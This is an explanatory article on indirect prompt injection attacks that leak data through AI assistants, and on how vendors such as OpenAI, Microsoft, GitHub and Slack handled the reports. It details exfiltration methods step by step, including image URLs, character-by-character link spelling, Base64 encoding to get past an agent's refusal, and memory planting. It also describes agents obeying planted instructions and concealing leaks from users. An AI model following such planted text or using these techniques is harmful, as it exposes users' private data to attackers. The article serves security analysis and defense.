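# Prompt injection incidents that cross company lines, and who was held responsible

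## How an AI assistant leaks data and who is involved

In an indirect prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in something an AI assistant will read, such as an email, a web page or a bug report, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its own user. If the assistant can open private files and send information out, the outsider can use it to obtain those files without a password. Since 2023, researchers have demonstrated such leaks in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and several smaller firms. The data often passes through software from several companies on its way out, so when a researcher reports the problem, each company can point to a part of the path that belongs to another company.

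### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

The language model inside an assistant works on one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the assistant has fetched, and the model computes a likely continuation. Nothing in this process reliably separates instructions from other text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate adds hidden text telling the system to approve the application, the model may treat that text as an instruction.

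Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form field. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make it impossible for the database to treat the field's contents as a command. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because a database handles commands and data differently and a model does not. Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or scan for signs of an attack. Each measure makes a successful attack less likely without ruling it out. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the computer security term "confused deputy", which means a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. The system's owner therefore keeps some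 risk that no add-on product removes, and if the owner cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

OpenAI similarly wrote of its own browser agent, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. In one internal test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

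Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* and listed its possible harms, including data theft. They showed that Microsoft's Bing chat would follow instructions hidden from human visitors to a web page. They also predicted that assistants would read a hostile email, look up personal data and email it to someone else.

How often such attacks work depends heavily on the test. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Every model failed some of the time, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%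 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not as a real-world frequency.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer command-line tasks, with instructions planted in files, settings and program output. An AI grader judged that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than those on sale in late 2026, so the averages are a poor guide to current products. Scores on a standard knowledge test only weakly predicted resistance to the attacks. This finding matters more than the averages, because it gives no reason to expect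 that greater ability alone will make models safer.

### The lethal trifecta

A model that follows planted text can still leak nothing if it has no secrets to read or nowhere to send them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination that turns a planted instruction into a theft. Simon Willison is a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. The trifecta consists of:

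- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have supplied
- the ability to communicate with the outside world

The exfiltration channel is the route by which the data gets out. It can be as simple as a public comment, a link for the user to click, or an image that loads from the attacker's web server.

The parts of an AI assistant system can belong to different companies. In an invented example, a small furniture maker uses an AI assistant to handle customer complaints. The company that sells the assistant rents its model from a model company. Complaints arrive through a helpdesk company's website, where anyone can open a ticket. A storage company stores the furniture maker's contracts, and the assistant reaches them through that company's connector.

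1. A stranger opens a ticket about a wobbly chair. Below the complaint stands a paragraph addressed to any AI system that handles the ticket. It asks for the dealer discounts in the contracts, written into the web address of a picture.
2. A clerk asks the assistant to summarize the morning's tickets.
3. The assistant fetches the ticket, and the model treats the paragraph as part of the job. It requests the contracts. The storage connector checks the clerk's permissions, finds them in order and returns the files.
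4. The model writes the summary and includes the picture. To display it, the clerk's browser requests the address from the stranger's server, and the discounts travel inside the request.

The clerk sees a tidy summary, perhaps with a small blank image in it. The untrusted content came in through the helpdesk company, the private data came from the storage company, and the data left through the assistant's own chat window. At least three of these companies could have stopped the leak, but each could say in good faith that its product had worked. The helpdesk accepted a complaint from a member of the public, the connector served an authorized user, and the chat window displayed a picture.

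A single tool can also combine all three elements. Willison gives the example of GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Willison's larger worry in that essay is that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. Willison lists cases going back to April 2023 and notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Willison thinks vendors can do nothing for users who assemble their own set of tools. That is a little too strong, because the assistant's maker in the example could refuse to load pictures from unknown servers whichever connectors its customers had chosen. But each added tool may give data another way out, and no single vendor sees all of these routes.

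The trifecta is a rule of thumb. Meta has turned it into a "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without human approval should have at most two of the properties in one session. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel called both ideas helpful for limiting damage. Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, also said that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties.

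### The parties

Six roles recur in the disputes.

| Party | What it controls | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training and serving the model, and so how readily it follows planted text | The model company |
| Deployer | What the assistant may read, do and display | The company that sells the assistant |
| Tool vendor | What a connector or server lets the agent fetch or change | The storage company, as maker of the connector |
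| Platform | Who may post content, and who can see it | The helpdesk company |
| Administrator | Which tools and settings an organization allows | The furniture maker's IT manager |
| End user | The task, and the approval of individual actions | The clerk |

One company often fills several of these roles. OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT Atlas and also runs the browser. A platform that publishes its own connector is also a tool vendor. When a company builds an assistant for its own staff, it is both the deployer and the administrator.

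The end user has the fewest ways to guard against a leak. OpenAI advises people who use its browser agent to limit the accounts it can reach, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid sweeping commands, such as telling it to take whatever action their email requires. This advice is sensible and supplements OpenAI's own defenses, but it still relies partly on users to prevent attacks hidden in text they cannot see. Most agents keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider those logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

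### What a company can do with a report

A researcher who finds a leak usually reports it privately to one or more of these parties. Companies give a fairly small set of answers, and a company may give several at once or change its answer later.

- A fix in the product. The company changes its software so that the reported attack stops working. Closing the exit is the common choice, and it leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.
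- An optional setting, which customers have to find and switch on.
- A documentation note that warns of the risk or recommends a safer configuration.
- A bounty, meaning a payment to the finder. Other customers may never hear of it.
- An advisory, the vendor's public notice that a product had a security flaw, with the affected versions and the remedy. A CVE may accompany it: an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which other organizations use to find and patch affected products.
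- An intended-behavior reply: the component works as designed, so there is nothing to fix.
- An architectural disclaimer, which places the flaw in the way components combine and holds that nobody can repair it inside one of them.
- A user-configuration disclaimer, which holds that the person who installed, connected or approved the tool accepted the risk.

Some vendor protections give customers much more than others. In August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft repaired a leak in its Copilot assistant that the security firm Varonis had found. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, and the flaw has a public catalogue number, CVE-2026-24301. A setting can offer far less protection than its label suggests. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a leak from Rovo,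 the software company Atlassian's AI agent, that could happen even if an administrator had restricted web search for the whole organization.

The two disclaimers are sometimes legitimate. In the furniture example, the model company reasonably says that it cannot know which connectors a customer will attach, and the IT manager did approve the storage connector. But when every party makes this kind of argument about the same path, nobody changes anything.

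Repairing a flaw, admitting fault and bearing legal liability are also separate matters. A company can block a route by which data leaks because the change is cheap and the publicity is bad, while maintaining that its product behaved as designed. An advisory or a CVE records that a product had a weakness, but does not establish that the vendor was careless. Liability, meaning a duty to compensate someone or pay a penalty, depends on contracts and statutes, and a court or regulator decides it if the parties cannot agree. Microsoft's repair of Copilot therefore shows which company acted, but not who would have owed what to a customer whose data had leaked.

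### Claims about a part and claims about the whole

A component claim is a security statement about one party's product, such as that a connector never exceeds the user's permissions. An end-to-end claim is a security statement about the combined system, such as that a stranger who can open a helpdesk ticket cannot obtain the contracts. In the furniture example, every component claim could be true even though the end-to-end claim was false.

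Even within one company, it is hard to say where one component ends and another begins. In September 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it has since replaced. On a set of attacks that the security firm Gray Swan took from its public competitions, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. Gray Swan also built a much stronger automated attacker and trained it on the same 40 coding scenarios it was tested on. That attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. When Anthropic turned on filters that check incoming text for planted instructions, the rate fell to 12.80%.

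All the successful attacks in the unfiltered test went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate safety filter, meant to catch dangerous hacking requests, had diverted about 64% of the requests to that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly, and no attack on those succeeded. Anthropic considers the test far easier for attackers than real conditions. Still, a statement about Fable 5.1 alone would have been very different from one about the service that customers reach under its name, and neither would have covered a connector from another vendor.

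### Limits of the evidence

Most of the documented cases are demonstrations in which a researcher plants the text, plays the victim and shows the data arriving. Confirmed thefts are much rarer in the public record. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, although it would have missed the top ten if ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop these attacks, so that few clean examples reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if criminals had easier methods or if victims did not notice the attacks. The concealed attacks in the competition make it quite plausible that victims did not notice. Incident counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

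Many of the people who find these leaks also sell protection against them. PromptArmor's page on the Rovo leak links to the firm's prices and a form for booking product demos. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells in the same market, and Gray Swan sells automated attack testing. This commercial motive is a reason for caution about how severe a finder says a leak was, and about which products get attention. It is a weaker reason to doubt the demonstration itself, and a company that repairs the reported flaw in its product has confirmed the main finding.

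The correspondence between the finder and the vendor is the weakest part of the record. The finder typically publishes a timeline that quotes a few sentences from the vendor's emails, and the vendor publishes a short statement or nothing. Readers therefore see only the part of a refusal that the finder chose to quote, and they cannot tell what the vendor was doing internally at the time. If the vendor publishes an advisory, readers at least have the company's own account. Repairs on a vendor's servers, like Microsoft's to Copilot, are also hard to examine because customers have no old version to compare with the new one and outsiders can no longer reproduce the original leak.

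## ChatGPT: leaks through images and links, 2023–2026

One of the earliest disputes of this kind began in spring 2023, when researchers found that a stranger's text could make ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's conversation. OpenAI at first planned no change, then partly blocked this method about eight months later. Researchers have kept finding ways around its blocks since then. GitHub had a similar but shorter history with its coding assistant, Copilot Chat.

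### How a picture carries data out

Chat assistants write their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses a few punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and pictures. The notation for a picture includes the picture's web address. The chat page converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser fetches the picture without waiting for a click. Anyone can add extra text to the end of a web address, and the server that receives the request usually logs the whole address.

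Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes the blog Embrace The Red, described the resulting leak in *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023). Plugins were add-ons through which ChatGPT could use other companies' services. One of them, WebPilot, fetched web pages for the user, and with it the attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page.
2. The user asks ChatGPT about the page, and the plugin fetches its text.
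3. OpenAI's model follows the instructions. It summarizes the earlier conversation and writes a picture address on the attacker's server, with the summary at the end.
4. OpenAI's chat page converts the answer into HTML, picture included.
5. The user's browser requests the picture, and the attacker reads the summary in the server's log.

The plugin and the browser did only what users expect. OpenAI made both the model and the chat page, so it could block the images even if the model still followed planted instructions.

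### "Won't fix"

At the end of March 2023, Roman Samoilenko found that ChatGPT could leak data through images. Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, pointed out that Samoilenko's image was a single pixel, too small for a user to notice. A few days later, Rehberger independently found the same flaw in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat. He reported it to Microsoft on 8 April and to OpenAI on 9 April.

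The two companies gave opposite answers. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and told Rehberger on 15 June that it had put a fix in place. Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* that the fix appeared to rely at least partly on a Content Security Policy, in which a website sends the browser a list of the domains it may load material from. Microsoft's list allowed images from only four Bing addresses.

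OpenAI told Rehberger that loading pictures was a feature and that it planned no changes. The final status of his report was "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. OpenAI had no bug bounty program when Rehberger first wrote, so they discussed the issue by email. OpenAI's side is known only through Rehberger's summary.

The reply became harder to defend as OpenAI added features. With plugins, a web page or video transcript could carry an attacker's text into the chat, and Rehberger asked for a "security contract" stating who was responsible for what. By September 2023, Rehberger was complaining that OpenAI left security to plugin developers and end users. OpenAI's store rules required plugins to ask before acting, but Rehberger said OpenAI did not enforce this consistently. Some developers acted on their own. Zapier, which connects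 office software, quickly fixed a bug that had let ChatGPT send email without the user's confirmation.

A demonstration from that month shows why repairs by individual plugin makers were not enough. ChatGPT followed planted instructions to use whatever plugin the user had enabled to document the whole conversation. This produced a document, a diagram or a video with the conversation in its subtitles, depending on the plugin. The plugin stored the result on its own company's server and returned a link to the user. The attacker could not see that link, so the planted text also included an instruction to put it into an image address. OpenAI's chat page then sent the link to the attacker, which gave them access to the entire conversation. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft of this work on 23 September and received only an automated response.

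Rehberger had meanwhile noticed that the flaw was becoming harder to fix. A fix would have been simple in April, according to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, but more and more plugins were coming to rely on ChatGPT loading images from any server, and a strict block would break them.

### The url_safe check and the apps without it

In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a check called url_safe. Before displaying a picture, the ChatGPT website sent the picture's address to OpenAI's servers, and it did not load the picture if the address failed the check. Rehberger tried the check on the morning it appeared and published the results in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. In a post of the same name on 21 December, Willison (2023) called the solution "half-baked". OpenAI's first repair came up to 256 days after Rehberger reported the vulnerability,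 compared with 68 days at Microsoft.

OpenAI did not publish the criteria for a safe address. Rehberger created one picture address for each of the 26 letters and 10 digits, all on a server that the check normally blocked, and found that ChatGPT displayed nine of the 36 pictures. An attacker could use such addresses to spell out a short text, one picture per character. This was slow and easy to notice, but versions of the method have got past several later defenses.

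Another weakness was that the check relied on the website to ask OpenAI's servers for a verdict and act on it, so OpenAI had to build the same step into every other ChatGPT app. The iPhone app lacked it in December 2023, and Rehberger suspected that the Android app did too. In 2024 OpenAI released new Mac and Android apps, again without the check, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

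By May 2024, ChatGPT had a memory, which stores facts about the user for later conversations. A web page could plant an instruction there that made the Mac app send the attacker everything the user typed from then on, along with every reply. When Rehberger reported that month that web pages could write to the memory, OpenAI closed his report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security one. He demonstrated the complete leak in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. The fix stopped the app from leaking data through images, but web pages could still plant memories.

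### Trusted addresses that attackers could use

The url_safe check judged many addresses by their domain, and some trusted sites let any customer store files or redirect visitors. In October 2024 Rehberger reported several bypasses to OpenAI. One used windows.net, the domain of Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, where anyone can open an account and read the log of requests to it. Some of the bypasses still worked when Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* appeared in 2025. Rehberger had repeatedly asked OpenAI about a fix over the preceding month but received no update.

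Attacks could now do more damage, because ChatGPT had gained access to earlier conversations and to other companies' services. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* (2025) describes an attack on a user who had connected ChatGPT to Google Drive. The user asked ChatGPT to summarize an uploaded document that contained instructions in tiny white type. ChatGPT instead searched the user's Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves, and put them in the address of an image. The url_safe check blocked the first version of the attack, which used an unknown server, but allowed the second, which used Azure storage.

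Google's service stored the keys, OpenAI's product found and displayed them, and Microsoft's storage recorded them for the attacker. Google had served an authorized user and Microsoft a paying customer. OpenAI had decided to treat any address on Microsoft's storage domain as safe, although it could not know who rented the storage.

The security firm Tenable found another trusted route through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing's search results give each website a bing.com address that forwards visitors to the real one. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), ChatGPT's URL check accepted all bing.com addresses, including those that forwarded the browser to an attacker's site. Nobody can add text to these addresses, so Tenable had Bing list one page for each letter of the alphabet, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by loading the page for each letter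 in turn.

OpenAI had also built a barrier inside ChatGPT by passing web pages to a second model that could not see the user's memories or conversation. In *HackedGPT* (2025), Tenable's researchers got past this barrier too, using a blog comment that told the second model to end its summary with instructions for ChatGPT. When the user sent a follow-up message, ChatGPT reread the conversation and followed the instructions, which appeared to be part of its own earlier answer. A formatting bug hid them from the user.

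Tenable sent its report on the Bing addresses in December 2024. OpenAI acknowledged it the same day, but Tenable's log for 2025 shows five requests for a status update and no substantive answer before publication. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) records that OpenAI told Tenable on 11 July 2025, about a related report, that it had improved the check. Rehberger dates the changes that stopped the published bypasses to around August 2025. Tenable still listed several of its demonstrations as working on ChatGPT 5 in November, so it is unclear exactly when each one stopped working.

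### Leaks from OpenAI's own servers

Pictures leak data through the user's browser. In 2025 the security firm Radware showed that ChatGPT's Deep Research agent could leak data without going through that browser. Deep Research spends up to half an hour reading web pages and connected accounts and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on a user who had connected the agent to a Gmail account. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and the user asked for a report on the day's messages. The agent took an employee's name and address from another email, added them to a URL on the attacker's server, and opened the URL.

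This request came from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user nor an employer's security software could see it. Radware found no restriction comparable to url_safe on the addresses the agent could open.

The agent refused plain requests to send personal data, and it sometimes opened the attacker's address but left the data out. Radware got past this by telling the agent to rewrite the data in Base64, an easily reversible encoding, and presenting that as a security measure. The attack then worked every time in repeated tests. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September.

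OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to alter web addresses, so it could open them only as it found them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the company got around this rule within weeks. The attacker's email contained a complete address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening these addresses one after another, which the rule allowed because ChatGPT altered none of them.

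Radware also made the leak permanent by using a shared file to plant a memory that told ChatGPT to open the attacker's email before every answer. This worked because OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already read a connected account, but not from reading a connected account after using its memory. Radware reported these attacks on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. According to the press article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT would no longer open a link from an email unless the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it.

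### The 2026 rule

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI explained the principle behind this restriction in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* and an accompanying technical paper by Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell. Spânu and Shadwell reject a list of trusted sites because many respectable sites forward visitors elsewhere, as Bing did in Tenable's attack, and because a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

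OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that collects public web pages as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. If it has already recorded the exact, complete address that ChatGPT is about to open, ChatGPT may load that address automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation. Rehberger adds, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, that ChatGPT also accepts an address the user has typed into the chat.

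The reasoning is sound for the original attack. An address that was public before ChatGPT read a customer's passport number is very unlikely to contain that number. The windows.net and bing.com routes also lose most of their value, because the site's reputation no longer matters.

The rule does not stop an attacker from extracting a secret one character at a time. The attacker could publish 36 ordinary pages, wait until the crawler has recorded them, and plant text that assigns each page a letter or digit. The order in which ChatGPT opens the pages would then spell out the secret, even though none of the addresses contains it. Rehberger first described a version of this attack in 2023 and notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges it.

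If the attacker has *N* pages, each request reveals at most log₂ *N* bits. That is about 5 bits for 36 pages and about 10 bits for 1,000 pages, which is enough to encode any three digits. Leaking a nine-digit identity number would take nine requests with the small set, at one digit per request, and three with the large one. The rule therefore makes it much harder to steal a long document but does less to protect a short password.

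Rehberger suggests that OpenAI also stop ChatGPT from opening the same address twice in one session. This would help because most secrets repeat some characters. But Radware had already used separate addresses for each position in the text, partly to keep the letters in order. An attacker who did the same for a nine-character secret would need 324 recorded pages instead of 36, which is more work but still feasible.

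OpenAI says it aims to prevent the agent from quietly leaking user data "through the URL itself". It lists several things the rule does not guarantee, including that a page is free of harmful instructions. Read literally, the aim does not cover a leak through the order of requests, though a customer could easily take it for a broader promise.

In a later 2026 post on agent design, OpenAI wrote that the same mechanism covered its Atlas browser and Deep Research, and that a similar one covered small applications that run inside ChatGPT. Data could still leak in other ways. On 20 February 2026, about three weeks after explaining the rule, OpenAI closed another hidden channel, found by the security company Check Point. According to The Hacker News (2026), a single malicious prompt could have used the channel to leak messages and uploaded files, though there was no evidence that anyone had done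 so. An address check also does little against a link that contains no secret but leads to a fake login page. When the security firm Permiso planted text in a software project's description, ChatGPT ended its summary of the project with a false account alert and a link.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced an optional setting for customers who want more protection, and later extended it to personal accounts. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, switches off Deep Research and agent mode, and may keep pictures out of ordinary answers. These limits block some ways for data to leave, whatever the model has read. OpenAI still does not guarantee that no data can leave, and the setting does not affect network access in Codex, its coding agent. In company workspaces, it does not automatically turn off connected apps, so the administrator has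 to judge which apps to trust and whether an outsider could see what each one writes.

### The leak in OpenAI's log viewer

Rehberger still worried that some OpenAI developers might not know about the 2026 rule and would build features without it. A case from two months earlier shows how that can happen. OpenAI sells other companies access to its models through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the models. It also gives those companies a web page where their developers can read the recorded conversations. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* showed that this page loaded images from any address.

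To demonstrate the leak, PromptArmor built a mock application of the kind banks use to verify customers' identities.

1. The application collected a customer's passport and financial details, together with material from the web. A third party had planted instructions in that material.
2. OpenAI's model followed the instructions and wrote a picture address containing the customer's details.
3. A second model, which the application's developer had added as a safeguard, recognized the answer as malicious. The application did not display it.
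4. The developer opened OpenAI's log viewer to find out what had gone wrong.
5. The log viewer displayed the blocked answer, picture included, and the developer's browser sent the customer's details to the attacker.

The developer's safeguard had worked, but investigating its alarm caused the leak. An application that strips out images could leak data in the same way. Its user might see an oddly empty answer and press the thumbs-down button, which flags the conversation for a developer to review. Neither the bank nor the developer could change how OpenAI's page displayed text. PromptArmor found the same flaw in five more places, including a starter application that OpenAI supplies for developers to build on. A fix to that application by OpenAI would not automatically reach products already built from it.

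PromptArmor reported the leak on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI. PromptArmor supplied reproduction steps and answered questions on four further days. On 4 December the report was closed as "not applicable". PromptArmor then published its findings. OpenAI responded that it had never seen the report because Bugcrowd had assessed it, and confirmed the flaw was real. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI reopened the report and indicated a fix was under way.

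OpenAI's explanation is plausible, so the first refusal may not have been a considered decision by its own security staff. But OpenAI chose to have Bugcrowd screen its reports, and the effect on customers was the same. Bugcrowd did pass on other reports, including ShadowLeak, which it sent to OpenAI within a day. PromptArmor suggests that prompt injection is hard to sort into the usual categories of security flaw. This case shows the difficulty, because the attacker, the application and the leak each belonged to a different organization. But the type of flaw was not new. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes how Microsoft fixed the same image leak in one of its own developer tools when OpenAI's answer for ChatGPT was still "won't fix".

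### GitHub Copilot Chat

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, quickly accepted its first report of a picture leak. In early 2024, Copilot Chat, which answers questions about a developer's code, would also follow instructions hidden in that code and display a picture from any server. Rehberger reported this on 25 February. GitHub confirmed on 6 March that this was a valid bug it was already tracking, and confirmed a fix on 12 June, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*. Rehberger had the impression that Copilot Chat no longer displayed any Markdown pictures, but Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* described the fix as a block on pictures from untrusted domains.

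In June 2025 the security company Legit Security found a way to leak data from Copilot Chat on GitHub's website through GitHub's own domain, which GitHub trusted. The 2024 report had covered Copilot Chat inside a code editor. The website's Content Security Policy already prevented browsers from loading pictures from other companies' servers. But developers put outside pictures in their project descriptions, so GitHub runs a relay called Camo. When someone saves a page with an outside picture, GitHub replaces the picture's address with a Camo address that has a cryptographic signature. Camo fetches the picture only if the signature is valid.

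This should have stopped the leak, because the model cannot produce a valid signature for an address it has just made up. As Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains, the attacker did not need it to:

1. The attacker asked GitHub in advance to sign one picture address for each letter and symbol. Each picture was a single transparent pixel on the attacker's server.
2. The attacker proposed a change to the victim's project and hid the list of addresses and the instructions in an invisible comment, a feature that GitHub offers.
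3. The victim asked Copilot Chat about the proposed change. Copilot Chat could read everything the victim could, including private projects.
4. Copilot Chat spelled out the private text in invisible pictures. Camo fetched them one by one from the attacker's server, which recorded the order.

Legit Security used this to extract the description of an unpatched security flaw from a private project and to make Copilot Chat search the victim's code for access keys to Amazon's cloud service. GitHub fixed the leak by disabling all images in Copilot Chat, a change it had made by 14 August 2025. Legit Security published its findings on 8 October, according to the OECD's listing, *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), so customers were protected before attackers could read the method.

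GitHub also blamed a Copilot leak on its own display code, citing "insecure output handling in the Copilot client interfaces" in an undated bug-bounty summary reproduced in Vulners' *GitHub*. It responded by loading pictures only from trusted domains and warning users about links.

In July 2025, Tenable told GitHub that instructions hidden in filenames could lead Copilot Chat to send data out if the user approved certain actions. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, GitHub replied that this was not a security issue and that its "Workspace Trust" setting, which lets users mark a project as safe, should deal with it. With this user-configuration disclaimer, GitHub declined responsibility for actions that a user had approved, though it took responsibility for images that loaded without a click.

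### How well closing the exit works

The dates allow a rough comparison of how long the repairs took.

| Product and route | Report | Repair | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, pictures | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 68 days |
| ChatGPT website, pictures | 9 April 2023 | By 21 December 2023, partial | Up to 256 days |
| Copilot Chat, pictures | 25 February 2024 | 12 June 2024 | 108 days |
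| ChatGPT, trusted domains | October 2024 | Around August 2025 | About 10 months |
| Copilot Chat, CamoLeak | June 2025 | By 14 August 2025 | About 2 months |
| Deep Research, ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days |
| OpenAI log viewer | 17 November 2025 | Under way on 22 January 2026 | 66 days to reopening |

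Some repair dates are only the days a company told the researcher about a fix, so differences of a week or two mean little. The 2023 gap between Microsoft and OpenAI, which received the same report within a day of each other, is too large to explain this way.

In all these cases, the company that displayed the answer or sent the request could close the leak without a model that resisted planted text, and without help from Google, a plugin maker or the owner of the hostile web page. This is strong evidence that companies can act before researchers solve prompt injection. ShadowLeak calls for a broader description of the responsible party, because Deep Research displayed nothing to the user. Whoever operated the software that made the outgoing request had control.

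Blocking one way of leaking data rarely ended the problem. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to keep showing images and opening links, so it tried to separate safe addresses from unsafe ones, and attackers looked for mistakes in that check. OpenAI also kept releasing apps and agents that lacked the check. GitHub made an exception for images served through Camo, its image proxy. It eventually disabled images in Copilot Chat altogether, which left attackers no images to spell out data with but also took a feature away from users. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode makes a similar trade-off, but only for customers who turn it on.

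Responsibility is harder to assign when the assistant's answers appear in another company's product. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram often open links automatically to build previews. If an AI agent posts a link to an attacker's site with private data in the address, the preview request sends that data to the attacker before anyone clicks. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run through Telegram, was vulnerable to this by default. The agent's developer does not control Telegram's software, but may still be able to prevent the leak. Rehberger observed that a program posting to Slack can tell Slack not to preview its links, as reported by Willison (2024). Turning off previews does not help if the user clicks the link, which was the route at issue in the 2024 dispute over Slack's own AI assistant.

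## Slack AI: "intended behavior", 2024

Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, offers an assistant called Slack AI that answers questions about a company's messages. In August 2024 PromptArmor told Slack that one employee could use the assistant to get secrets out of another employee's private channel. Slack replied that its search worked as intended. PromptArmor published its findings a day later, and Slack patched the product the same day.

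### How the key got out

A company's Slack account is called a workspace, and people in it talk in channels. Only invited members can read a private channel, but anyone in the workspace can search and read a public channel, even if they never joined it. Slack AI answers a question by searching all the messages the user is allowed to read and passing the relevant ones to a language model together, in one context window.

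The main demonstration in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* went as follows:

1. A developer saves an API key in a private channel that has no other members.
2. The attacker, who has an account in the same workspace, creates a public channel and posts a message there. The message looks relevant to a search for the key. It asks for an error notice with a link for logging in again, and it marks the place in the link's address where the key should go.
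3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI retrieves the developer's message and the attacker's message.
4. The model follows the attacker's instructions and puts the real key into the address. Slack displays the error notice and the link.
5. The developer clicks the link, and the browser sends the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker never saw the developer's private channel. The developer never saw the attacker's channel either, although it was public. A public channel with a single member appears to other people only if they search for it, and large companies have far more channels than anyone can follow.

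Slack AI is supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but in this case it cited only the developer's own private channel. The attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results either, so a developer who became suspicious would have had trouble finding the cause.

PromptArmor also showed a simpler attack, in which a user asked for a summary of their manager's messages and Slack AI displayed a link to the attacker's site. The link contained no secret but could have led to a fake login page. Unlike in the first attack, the citation pointed to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations varied more or less at random. Two examples are too few to establish that, but the first shows that a company could not rely on citations to trace an attack.

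The attacker's message in the main demonstration named the service that the key belonged to. PromptArmor suspected that a more general message would also work, because the developer's search had brought up other messages about API keys, but it did not report testing this. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, likewise treated the key as only an example and worried more about how many chances an attacker has to plant text in a workspace.

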